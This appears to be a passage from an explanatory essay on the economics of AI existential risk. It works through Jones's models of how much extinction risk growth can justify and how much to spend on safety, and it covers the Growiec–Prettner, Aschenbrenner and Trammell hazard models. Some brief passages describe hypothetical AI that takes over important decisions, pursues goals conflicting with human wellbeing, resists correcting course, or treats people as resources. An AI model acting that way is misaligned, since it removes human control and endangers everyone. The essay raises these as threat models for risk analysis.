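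The answer then depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her if γ is 1 (known as log utility), a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero. With γ at 2, his formula for a year's wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Wellbeing at today's average is therefore 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. With log utility, wellbeing has no upper limit.

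The next table applies Jones's utility functions to a case that is not in his paper. People face a one-time risk of death, and the survivors consume more from then on. Each figure is the multiple of today's consumption that would make the risk just acceptable, assuming consumption would otherwise stay constant.

| One-off risk of death | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
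| 5% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.0 | no amount |
| 20% | 4.5 | no amount | no amount |
| 50% | 403 | no amount | no amount |

The three columns are almost the same for small risks, so we cannot use the extra pay that average workers demand for slightly dangerous jobs to determine which column is right. The way the price of risk changes as people get richer would be better evidence. Jones favours a γ above 1, which is also used in much of the economic literature, partly because he finds the consequences of the alternative unappealing. With log utility (γ = 1), a society offered infinite wealth should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

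### How long to run a dangerous technology

In the simpler of Jones's two models, a society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10 per cent and adds a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The society should continue as long as the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is no greater than the growth rate. With these figures, it should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, up from six times today.

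With log utility (γ = 1), the value of life rises so slowly that the society runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance that everybody dies. If γ is 2, the society stops the AI after 4.5 years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 per cent risk. But if the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the society should never turn the AI on at any of these values of γ, because a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption.

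Even the best gamble in this model can be worth much less than the same increase in consumption without the risk. When γ is 2, being 57 per cent richer with a 4 per cent risk of extinction is only as good as being 9 per cent richer with no risk. With log utility, the 55-fold increase in consumption with a one-in-three risk of extinction is worth about as much as a safe doubling.

Jones writes that the annual risks are made up, so none of these figures is a forecast. The simple model also assumes that growth stops when the AI is turned off. An extension on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year outside the AI period. In one of its cases, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the society no longer turns the AI on. Where AI brings very fast growth and γ is above 1, adding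 ordinary growth makes little difference.

### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and also allows AI to reduce deaths from disease. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, and life expectancy either stays the same or doubles to 200 years. The society makes a single decision and faces the whole extinction risk immediately. These are the largest risks it should accept:

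| What AI delivers | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, same life expectancy | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption, same life expectancy | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, doubled life expectancy | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, doubled life expectancy | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, going from fast growth to infinite consumption barely changes the acceptable risk, whereas doubling life expectancy multiplies it. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as extinction risk. In his model, society discounts the future by 1 per cent a year plus a death rate of 1 per cent. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes an unchanging stream of wellbeing worth a third more. Even if nobody became richer, that gain would offset a 25 per cent risk of extinction. Nearly all of the compensation in the last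 two rows therefore comes from another kind of safety, fewer deaths from cancer and heart disease.

Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption, but increases it if AI also extends lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone falls to 3.1 per cent if γ is 2 and 0.9 per cent if γ is 3. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. Part of that increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever and the extra people count as a benefit. In a simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50 per cent.

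The large figures also depend on comparing dangerous AI with no AI at all. If safer, more specialised systems could provide the same medical advances, people could live longer either way, so longer lives could not justify the danger. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption would then drop from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent.

### Limits that no gain can offset

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that such safer systems are possible. They favour "tool AI", which people use for specific problems, over AI agents that make decisions on people's behalf. Their example of a tool is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They also cite a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. No one has yet shown that such tools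 could do as much for medicine as agents could.

The broader argument comes from post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to stop pursuing growth as a goal. O'Neill and colleagues want societies to replace optimising with satisficing, which they define as meeting several "non-substitutable thresholds" at once without pursuing any single aim to the extreme. Their framework is the Doughnut, economist Kate Raworth's diagram. Its inner ring marks what people need, such as health and education, and its outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can bear. In a hypothetical case, AI improves health and education but worsens employment, equality and water use. Under the Doughnut, each shortfall remains a failure however large the gains elsewhere, even if someone who added everything up might call the result progress.

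This is the logic of strong sustainability, and it leads O'Neill and colleagues to propose caps on data centres' energy use and budgets for computing power. They propose these limits because they expect that greater efficiency alone would lead people to use more. They also fear that an advanced AI trained to pursue endless growth could treat people as resources for its own expansion. *To Infinity and Beyond!* (Naudé, 2026) makes a related criticism of growth theory, which it argues takes for granted that one resource can easily replace another.

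O'Neill and colleagues do not test whether AI would be safer in a post-growth economy, and they set no threshold for extinction risk. But their view that more income does little for people's wellbeing once their needs are met is close to Jones's. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the average American could gain at most a sixth from unlimited wealth. Both arguments imply that wealth is weak compensation for a large risk. They differ over longer lives, which can offset the risk in Jones's model but would not excuse breaching another threshold under the Doughnut.

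One objection to refusing every trade between safety and other goods is that it would rule out ordinary activities such as driving to work or taking a job on a building site. The $10 million value of life in Jones's calculation implies that someone will accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for about $1,000. A rule against any increase in risk would forbid surgery as well as AI, and it would not settle whether to release a system that might cause one disaster and prevent another.

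A supporter of strong sustainability can answer this objection by setting the limit above zero, for instance at a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction per year, and letting people trade safety for wealth as they like below it. But someone then has to explain why the limit should be 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 1,000, probably by weighing the danger against what people would give up. A fixed limit still has a practical advantage, because a company that weighs risk against profit each time can always find a reason for one more exception.

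### A cyberattack and an extinction

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI helps attackers shut down a country's banks and hospital computers for two weeks, at a cost of 2 per cent of a year's output. If AI raises the chance of such an attack by 20 percentage points a year, the expected annual loss is 0.4 per cent of output. A country whose output is 3 per cent higher because of AI can repair the damage, pay the victims and still be richer than it would have been without AI. Weak sustainability works reasonably well here because most of what the attack destroys is replaceable.

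Compensation works less well for patients who die while a cyberattack keeps computers down, since no payment afterwards can help them. Even the financial losses may fall on people who gained nothing from AI, and they are compensated only if somebody actually pays them. The country can recover only if it has kept copies of its data that the attackers could not reach, and has engineers who know how to restore them. The copies and the engineers are worth protecting as critical capital even when the harm can be compensated. Banning every AI system that might contribute to such an attack would cost far more than keeping the copies.

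After an extinction, nobody is left to rebuild or be compensated, so any compensation has to come beforehand, as a better life for the people who accept the risk. Jones calculates whether that better life is worth the danger. O'Neill and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. With γ at 2 or 3, somebody who believed the risk of extinction was 10 per cent should refuse AI if it offered only wealth, even infinite wealth. They should accept it if it also doubled life expectancy and nothing safer could do the same.

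Even this may overstate how easily wealth can make up for less safety. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people see the two differently, and they have a good reason to, because if 10 per cent died, the other nine-tenths of humanity could still have children and repair what was lost.

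People would also disagree about how much risk to accept for more wealth, though they would all have to share the same risk. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and an extinction risk of 2 per cent a year, a person on average American consumption would never turn the AI on. Someone with the same preferences living on $20,000 a year would run it for more than five years, accepting a 10 per cent risk of extinction over that time to reach about $34,000. A vote might settle the matter, but the losing side would bear the same risk as the winners, and future generations would have no vote.

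Jones leaves out spending to lower the risk, though he notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen. The forum extension tests a six-month pause for safety research that lowers the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the research achieves the larger reduction. In the other cases, the harm from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of the added safety. Safety work that removed the risk without delaying growth would be far more valuable. For the society with γ at 2 that stops after four and a half years, it would turn a gamble as good as a 9 per cent rise in consumption into a safe rise of 57 per cent.

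## How much of the gains to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much a society should pay for safety work that could lower the risk without delaying growth. Jones again values a life at roughly $10 million, the figure US agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years at $5,000 a year. That is nearly 6 per cent of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5.

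The calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general, whatever one thinks about future generations.

The calculation also assumes that the programme would remove the whole risk, since $100,000 is the value of doing so. If the same programme removed only a tenth of the risk, each person should pay at most $10,000, or 0.6 per cent of GDP a year. Jones calls the calculation "incomplete" for this reason in his slides of August 2025.

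Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas it is much less clear what a trillion dollars for AI safety would be spent on.

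### Jones's model

To bring in the effectiveness of spending, Jones models a society as a single person with income y, who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The danger comes once, after T years, and either kills everyone or passes. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is wellbeing from consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction given safety spending x, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts the future. Income does not depend on x, so safety spending never slows AI down. Unlike in Jones's earlier paper, society cannot turn the AI off.

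The best amount of spending satisfies the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If the loss exceeds the benefit even for the first dollar, the best amount to spend is zero.

Jones assumes that spending reduces risk along this curve:

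δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 per cent, money can remove up to half of it, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk to 0.75 per cent and spending two lowers it to 0.625 per cent, but no amount lowers it below 0.5 per cent.

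The danger is ten years away, and people discount the future by 1 per cent a year. The curvature of utility (γ in the previous section) is 2. In ten years, a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of her life to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 122 times a year's consumption of $56,000. With these numbers, the first-order condition becomes:

e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

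Here x is the share of GDP that goes to safety in each of the ten years. At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so spending more is worthwhile. The two sides are equal, at about 3, when x is 0.158, so Jones's answer is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Spending that much lowers the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

If spending is half as effective, so that a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the removable risk, the best share to spend falls to 11.3 per cent. If a year's GDP removes only an eighth, the best share is zero, because even the first dollar costs more than the benefit it brings. Greater effectiveness can also lower the best share. When a year's GDP removes 80 per cent of the removable risk, the best share is 12.5 per cent, because less money is needed.

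Jones's draft of March 2025 varies the other assumptions one at a time:

| Change from the main case | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
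| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

### Ten million simulations

Nobody knows the right values for these quantities, so Jones draws each one at random 10 million times from a range in which every value is equally likely. The extinction risk ranges from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable fraction from 0 to 100 per cent, and the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 per cent. A life is worth between $5 million and $15 million, and the danger is 5 to 20 years away.

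| | People alive today only | One future generation also counts | People alive today only, risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In the middle column, the future generation is as large as today's population, and each newborn's life is worth twice that of a 40-year-old. The figures come from the March draft, and the August slides repeat them. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

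In the first column, the recommended spending is above zero but below 1 per cent of GDP in fewer than 2 per cent of runs. The average of 8.1 per cent is a poor guide to any single case because it combines a third of runs in which society should spend nothing with others in which it should spend a tenth of its income or more.

### A problem with the units

The shares in both tables appear much too high, because the model measures costs and benefits over different lengths of time. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk in the main case is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would remove only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP, but would cost 1.58 years' GDP, almost four times as much.

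The mismatch arises because the equation measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. If both are in years, the 4.23 becomes 0.42, so the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and in Jones's main case society should spend nothing. This correction is simple arithmetic, not a published result, and Judith Chevalier and Danial Lashkari, the two economists who prepared comments on the paper, don't raise it.

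The next table solves the equation both ways, with everything except the extinction risk as in the main case:

| Extinction risk without spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share of GDP, matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With matching units, Jones's 15.8 per cent of GDP is the right share to spend on a risk ten times as large. When one future generation is counted in the main case, the justified share falls from 29.5 per cent of GDP to 2.7. In the simulations, the proportion of runs in which the best share is zero would rise from 33 per cent to roughly 85. If the risk can be as high as 10 per cent, about half of the runs would still justify some spending.

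People who think the danger is large can therefore defend large budgets more easily. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With a 5 per cent risk, the corrected model still gives a budget of 8.3 per cent of GDP. But critics say the survey's questions are framed around catastrophe. Jones also claimed that a 1 per cent risk is enough to justify a large budget, which isn't true under his assumptions about effectiveness.

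Jones also offers a simpler rule. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life in years of consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. With a risk of 1 per cent and a life valued at 180 years of consumption, the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 per cent. This is a share of one year's GDP, so it needs the same correction. Spread over ten years, it comes to 0.18 per cent a year, which would still be about $56 billion a year for the United States.

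### Whether to build it at all

None of these calculations depends on how much automation adds to the economy. Jones's society pays for safety out of its whole income, and a large danger justifies a large budget even if AI brings in little. A rule that invests only a share of the gains may therefore not raise enough. If AI makes a country 3 per cent richer, a safety budget of 1 per cent of GDP would take a third of the gains, and a budget of 8 per cent would exceed them. A country that needed the larger budget to make AI acceptable would be better off without AI, if it had that choice.

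Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for that choice. They consider transformative AI, meaning systems that do every economically valuable task better than people, and break the route to disaster into four steps. Such AI has to arrive (with probability p₁) and take over important decisions (p₂). After that, either its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start (p₃), or they fit at first but the system cannot correct them when something changes (p₄). The probability of doom, which here means extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is:

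p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

With invented probabilities of 80, 50, 10 and 10 per cent, the first route to disaster contributes 4 per cent and the second 3.6, for a total risk of 7.6 per cent. If safety research ensured that every system started with the right goals, p₃ would be zero, but a risk of 4 per cent would remain. Spending only on the initial goals could therefore remove less than half of the risk.

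With the second route, the danger may also persist after a successful start. Growiec and Prettner's examples include a pollutant whose effects appear late and an AI that resists changing course when climate change makes it necessary. They therefore model a hazard that can last as long as the AI runs, whereas the danger in Jones's model occurs only once.

They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay large amounts to reduce the risk of extinction. If the risk cannot fall to zero, she would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This result assumes a realistic degree of risk aversion. It can change only if wellbeing can rise without limit as wealth grows, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

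Jones's utility function, which is not the one used in their paper, helps show why a lasting hazard matters so much. With γ at 2, unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing only a sixth above today's level. If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and would otherwise stay at today's level, they should refuse unlimited wealth that came with a permanent extinction hazard of more than 0.17 per cent a year, or about 15 per cent over a century.

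Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But the amount the planner would pay is a maximum price, and we can't infer from it how much safety can be bought.

### What people spend now

Figures for current spending are much rougher than these calculations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but gave no current figure. An often-quoted estimate of roughly $100 million worldwide is for 2024 and out of date. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist, takes Jones's 1 per cent of US GDP as $290 billion a year. Three OOMs (orders of magnitude) is a factor of 1,000, so the title implies that spending in October 2025 was below $290 million. The author is anonymous and wrote the post with AI help, so this figure is at best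 a rough indication, and it may already be too low.

A better estimate would first require deciding what counts as safety spending. Grants and the budgets of public institutes are fairly easy to add up, but they leave out the AI companies' own safety staff and computing power, which may be the largest item. Counting everything those companies call safety might include customer support and content filters, which do little to reduce the risk of extinction. Depending on what they include, two honest estimates could easily differ by a factor of five.

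Even so, the gap between current spending and Jones's proposals is very large. One per cent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate, so taking all of their revenue would raise only about a third of that amount. Taking 1 per cent of their revenue would raise about $1 billion. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* puts US spending on the threat from climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP. Jones's average of 8.1 per cent is many times as large, although the climate danger is far better documented.

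Societies may value their own survival less than Jones assumes, or at least act as though they do. Chevalier (2025) estimates in *Existential AI risk* that the United States halved the risk of a devastating asteroid impact by spending about $3 billion, which lowers the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that avoids about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of Jones's figure.

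Chevalier's estimate treats a strike by a "city-killer" asteroid on the United States as if it killed everyone in the country. If only asteroids that might end civilisation counted, the cost per life would be about $1.2 million, still far below $7.5 million. Few Americans seem to oppose the spending. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9 per cent thought NASA should leave asteroids alone.

Low spending on asteroid defense does not prove that low spending on AI safety is right. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries wait for each other to pay. Chevalier also notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending. If each government were responsible for a share in proportion to its GDP, each would have a reason to spend less than its share.

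### Risk reduction per dollar

The main objection to all these figures is that nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no record of failures as there is for car brakes or vaccines. Researchers can test whether a method makes a model deceive its users less often, but they cannot yet translate that result into a change in the probability of extinction.

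It is easier to calculate how effective the spending would have to be. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $1 trillion programme has to save 100,000 lives on average to be worth its cost. For a population of 340 million Americans, that means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent. The table shows the reduction required for other budgets, leaving out discounting and economic growth and counting only Americans alive today.

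| Yearly US budget for ten years | Total cost | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | 0.0003 percentage points |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.03 percentage points |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 percentage points |
| $2.5 trillion (8.1% of GDP) | $25 trillion | 0.74 percentage points |

If the risk is 1 per cent, a budget of $1 billion a year has to remove only a 3,400th of it to be worthwhile. Only someone very pessimistic about safety research would reject that. A budget of 8.1 per cent of GDP would have to remove almost three-quarters of the risk, but Jones assumes in his main case that money can remove at most half. In his August slides, he suggests that $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. That amount seems defensible, but only if it removes at least 3 per cent of the risk, and no study shows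 that it would.

The corrected answer of zero in Jones's main case is therefore a weak argument against a modest budget. Jones assumes a particular effect from spending a full year's GDP, which nobody has ever spent on anything like this, and derives the effect of the first billion from that. On his curve, $10 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points, a third of the reduction needed to break even. The first billions might do far better, because they would pay for the most promising projects, or they might achieve nothing.

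Jones deals with this uncertainty by trying almost every possible value for the effectiveness of safety spending and giving each the same weight. This shows which assumptions matter, but the equal weights aren't based on evidence. They imply that spending a year's GDP would, on average, remove about half of the removable risk, and a sceptic could just as reasonably assume a tenth. Lashkari asks what would happen if people were averse to unknown probabilities and prepared for the worst plausible case. They would spend more if the worst case they feared was that AI is very dangerous, but nothing if it was that safety research doesn't work, so caution alone does not determine how much to spend.

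Lashkari also doubts that safety investment can be separated from slower AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. If a safety test delays a new model by six months, the cost includes the lost output as well as the testers' salaries. The delay may also account for most of the benefit, so a government that counted only the salaries would misjudge both the cost and the benefit of the test.

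Jones's ranges also leave out the possibility that safety spending could raise the risk, for instance because a method developed for safety also helps companies build more powerful systems. Suppose a programme of $100 billion a year for ten years has an even chance of lowering the risk by 0.06 percentage points or having no effect. The average reduction is 0.03 points, just enough to break even. If the programme would raise the risk by 0.03 points instead of having no effect, the average reduction falls to 0.015 points, and the programme costs twice what it is worth.

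## Whether a fixed share is enough as the economy grows

Jones's estimates are for one danger and one level of income, but many proposals would fix the percentage for decades. A constant 1 per cent of output pays for ten times as much safety work once the economy is ten times as large. The larger economy may also be more dangerous, so a share that is enough today could be too small later.

### What a fixed share does to the hazard

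Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models an economy that produces ordinary consumption goods, C, and safety goods, H, which include anything from pollution controls to treaties on nuclear weapons. The hazard of extinction, or of a collapse just as permanent, is:

hazard = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The hazard rises by about ε per cent when consumption rises by 1 per cent, and falls by about β per cent when safety goods increase by 1 per cent. C and H are totals, not amounts per person, because the climate responds to total emissions.

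If a fixed share of workers and scientists works on safety, C and H eventually grow at the same rate as total output, Y. The hazard is then proportional to Y^(ε−β). In the table, the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year, a common benchmark that Aschenbrenner also uses. Output grows by 2 per cent a year, so output increases tenfold in about 115 years.

| ε − β | Yearly hazard after tenfold growth | Chance of surviving 200 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
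|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32% | 53% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 82% | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.03% | 92% | 90% |

A fixed share keeps the hazard constant only if ε and β are exactly equal. Aschenbrenner calls this a "knife-edge" assumption and says earlier economists made it implicitly by assuming that a constant tax on consumption could avert a given catastrophe forever. Even a constant hazard makes disaster almost certain in the long run. For example, a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a thousand years.

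Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β. Over the past century, world output and the danger from technology have both grown many times over, while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If β were larger, the danger should have fallen. But he found no good data on safety spending, and a few discoveries, such as nuclear fission, might explain the same history without a steady link between consumption and danger.

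If ε is larger than β, the safety share has to rise just to hold the hazard constant. Suppose ε is 1, β is 0.5 and a unit of output can become a unit of either consumption or safety goods. A society that starts with a safety share of 1 per cent then needs 8.5 per cent after tenfold growth, 39 per cent after hundredfold growth and 73 per cent after thousandfold growth. After thousandfold growth, it would still consume about 270 times as much as at the start. With the values in Aschenbrenner's simulation, where ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the share after tenfold growth is only 2.1 per cent.

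In some cases no share is enough. In Aschenbrenner's model, growth comes from new ideas and ideas come from people, so output per person grows at a rate proportional to population growth. In the estimates he cites, that rate is between half and twice the rate of population growth. With ε at 1 and β at one half, keeping the hazard constant means total consumption can grow only half as fast as output. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year and output by 3 per cent, consumption can grow by 1.5 per cent, and people get richer. If output grows by only 1.5 per cent, consumption can grow by 0.75 per cent, so people get poorer every year until life is no longer worth living. Aschenbrenner considers this second case "surprisingly possible".

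### Why richer people would pay a larger share

The idea that safety becomes more valuable as society gets richer comes from earlier work on health and dangerous inventions. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) shows that under standard preferences the value of life may rise faster than consumption. Society then prefers to give up some growth for safety.

With Jones's later utility function and a curvature γ of 2, a person on today's average American consumption would give up 0.6 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of losing a year of life. A person ten times as rich would give up about 6.5 per cent, because extra goods are worth much less to her and an extra year of life is worth slightly more. With log utility (γ = 1), the share rises only from 0.6 to 0.8 per cent.

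Health spending fits this pattern. Hall and Jones argue in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that standard preferences make health spending grow much faster than income. In a research summary also titled *Life and Growth*, Jones reported that health spending was rising as a share of GDP in every OECD country with data, though he attributed part of the US increase to American institutions. This is useful evidence about what people want, but weaker evidence about what they will do for AI safety, because AI safety is largely a public good, unlike a medical operation.

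### A hazard that rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner applied Jones's reasoning to risks that threaten everyone at once. He found that the hazard may rise while people are fairly poor and fall once they are rich enough to care more about survival. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have long discussed a similar one for pollution.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later paper with the same title, rebuild the argument on a simpler formula:

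hazard = k × A^a × x^b

A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the fraction they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it or by banning dangerous products that would have made them richer. The authors assume that a is above zero, so the hazard rises as technology advances if x stays fixed. They also assume that b is larger than a, so a society can always lower the hazard by freezing its consumption and putting all further growth into safety.

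With a at 1 and b at 2, as in their simulation, tenfold growth under a fixed share makes the hazard ten times as high. If people had been consuming everything they could, they would have to give up 68 per cent of what they could now consume to return the hazard to its old level. This is far more than the 8.5 per cent in the earlier example, mainly because the first few per cent of safety spending reduce the hazard much less under this formula. Raising the safety share from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the hazard by 30 per cent in that example and by only 2 per cent here, and nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth for AI.

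Trammell and Aschenbrenner then calculate what a planner would do if she discounted future wellbeing by 2 per cent a year. At first she gives up nothing for safety, because consumption is scarce and the future is worth comparatively little, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once giving up some consumption would do more good than harm, she lowers x and the hazard rate falls too. In the simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard rate is now about 0.1 per cent. It peaks at just under 0.2 per cent in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onward.

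In the long run, the fraction that people consume in this simulation shrinks by 1.2 per cent a year, halving every 58 years, so the best safety share approaches 100 per cent. Consumption still grows by 0.8 per cent a year. People who were already enormously rich could bear such a high safety share, though it seems absurd today.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year, and the total risk over all time stays below 100 per cent. If γ equals 1 (log utility), the hazard falls in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero. Most estimates from financial markets and working hours put γ above 1, but they come from people dealing with far smaller risks than extinction.

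### When faster growth lowers the total risk

In these models, the danger passes only when people become rich, so getting rich sooner can make them safer. Suppose a stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year. If society spends 50 years in it, the total risk is 9.5 per cent, but if it gets through in 25 years, the risk is 4.9 per cent. Staying at that stage is the worst choice in the long run, because society then faces the same hazard forever. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

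Aschenbrenner found a similar effect in his original model, where doubling population growth for 30 years raises the chance of long-run survival from 19.3 to 20.8 per cent. This gain depends on the economy staying permanently larger. A boom followed by an equal slump lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because people go through a period of higher hazard and end up no richer.

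The result also requires protection to speed up along with the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year, and that after t years policy has reduced it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² while technology has raised it in proportion to the square root of 1 + t. The total risk over all time is then 2 per cent. If technology accelerates and raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the total reaches 16 per cent within a century and approaches certainty after that. This case looks closer to AI than a balanced acceleration, because new models arrive every few months and a law or an inspectorate takes years to establish.

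Another exception is danger that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new AI model carries the same risk whether companies release ten a year or one, releasing models faster doesn't change the total risk unless it changes policy. Faster releases can increase the total, however, if haste makes each one more dangerous.

The next table combines both kinds of danger in an invented example. Existing technology has a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. Development adds 0.4 percentage points at today's pace, and this addition quadruples when the pace doubles. The last column gives the approximate total risk of making as much progress as today's pace produces in a year.

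| Pace of development | Time needed | Yearly hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 10 years | 0.104% | 1.04% |
| Half of today's | 2 years | 0.2% | 0.40% |
| Today's | 1 year | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| Twice today's | 6 months | 1.7% | 0.85% |

In this example, growth at half of today's pace is safest, and both near-stagnation and a race are considerably riskier. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the newest version of the argument, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter *Strategy* (2PM, 2026) infers that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That goes further than the quoted conclusion, because a positive growth rate can still be lower than today's.

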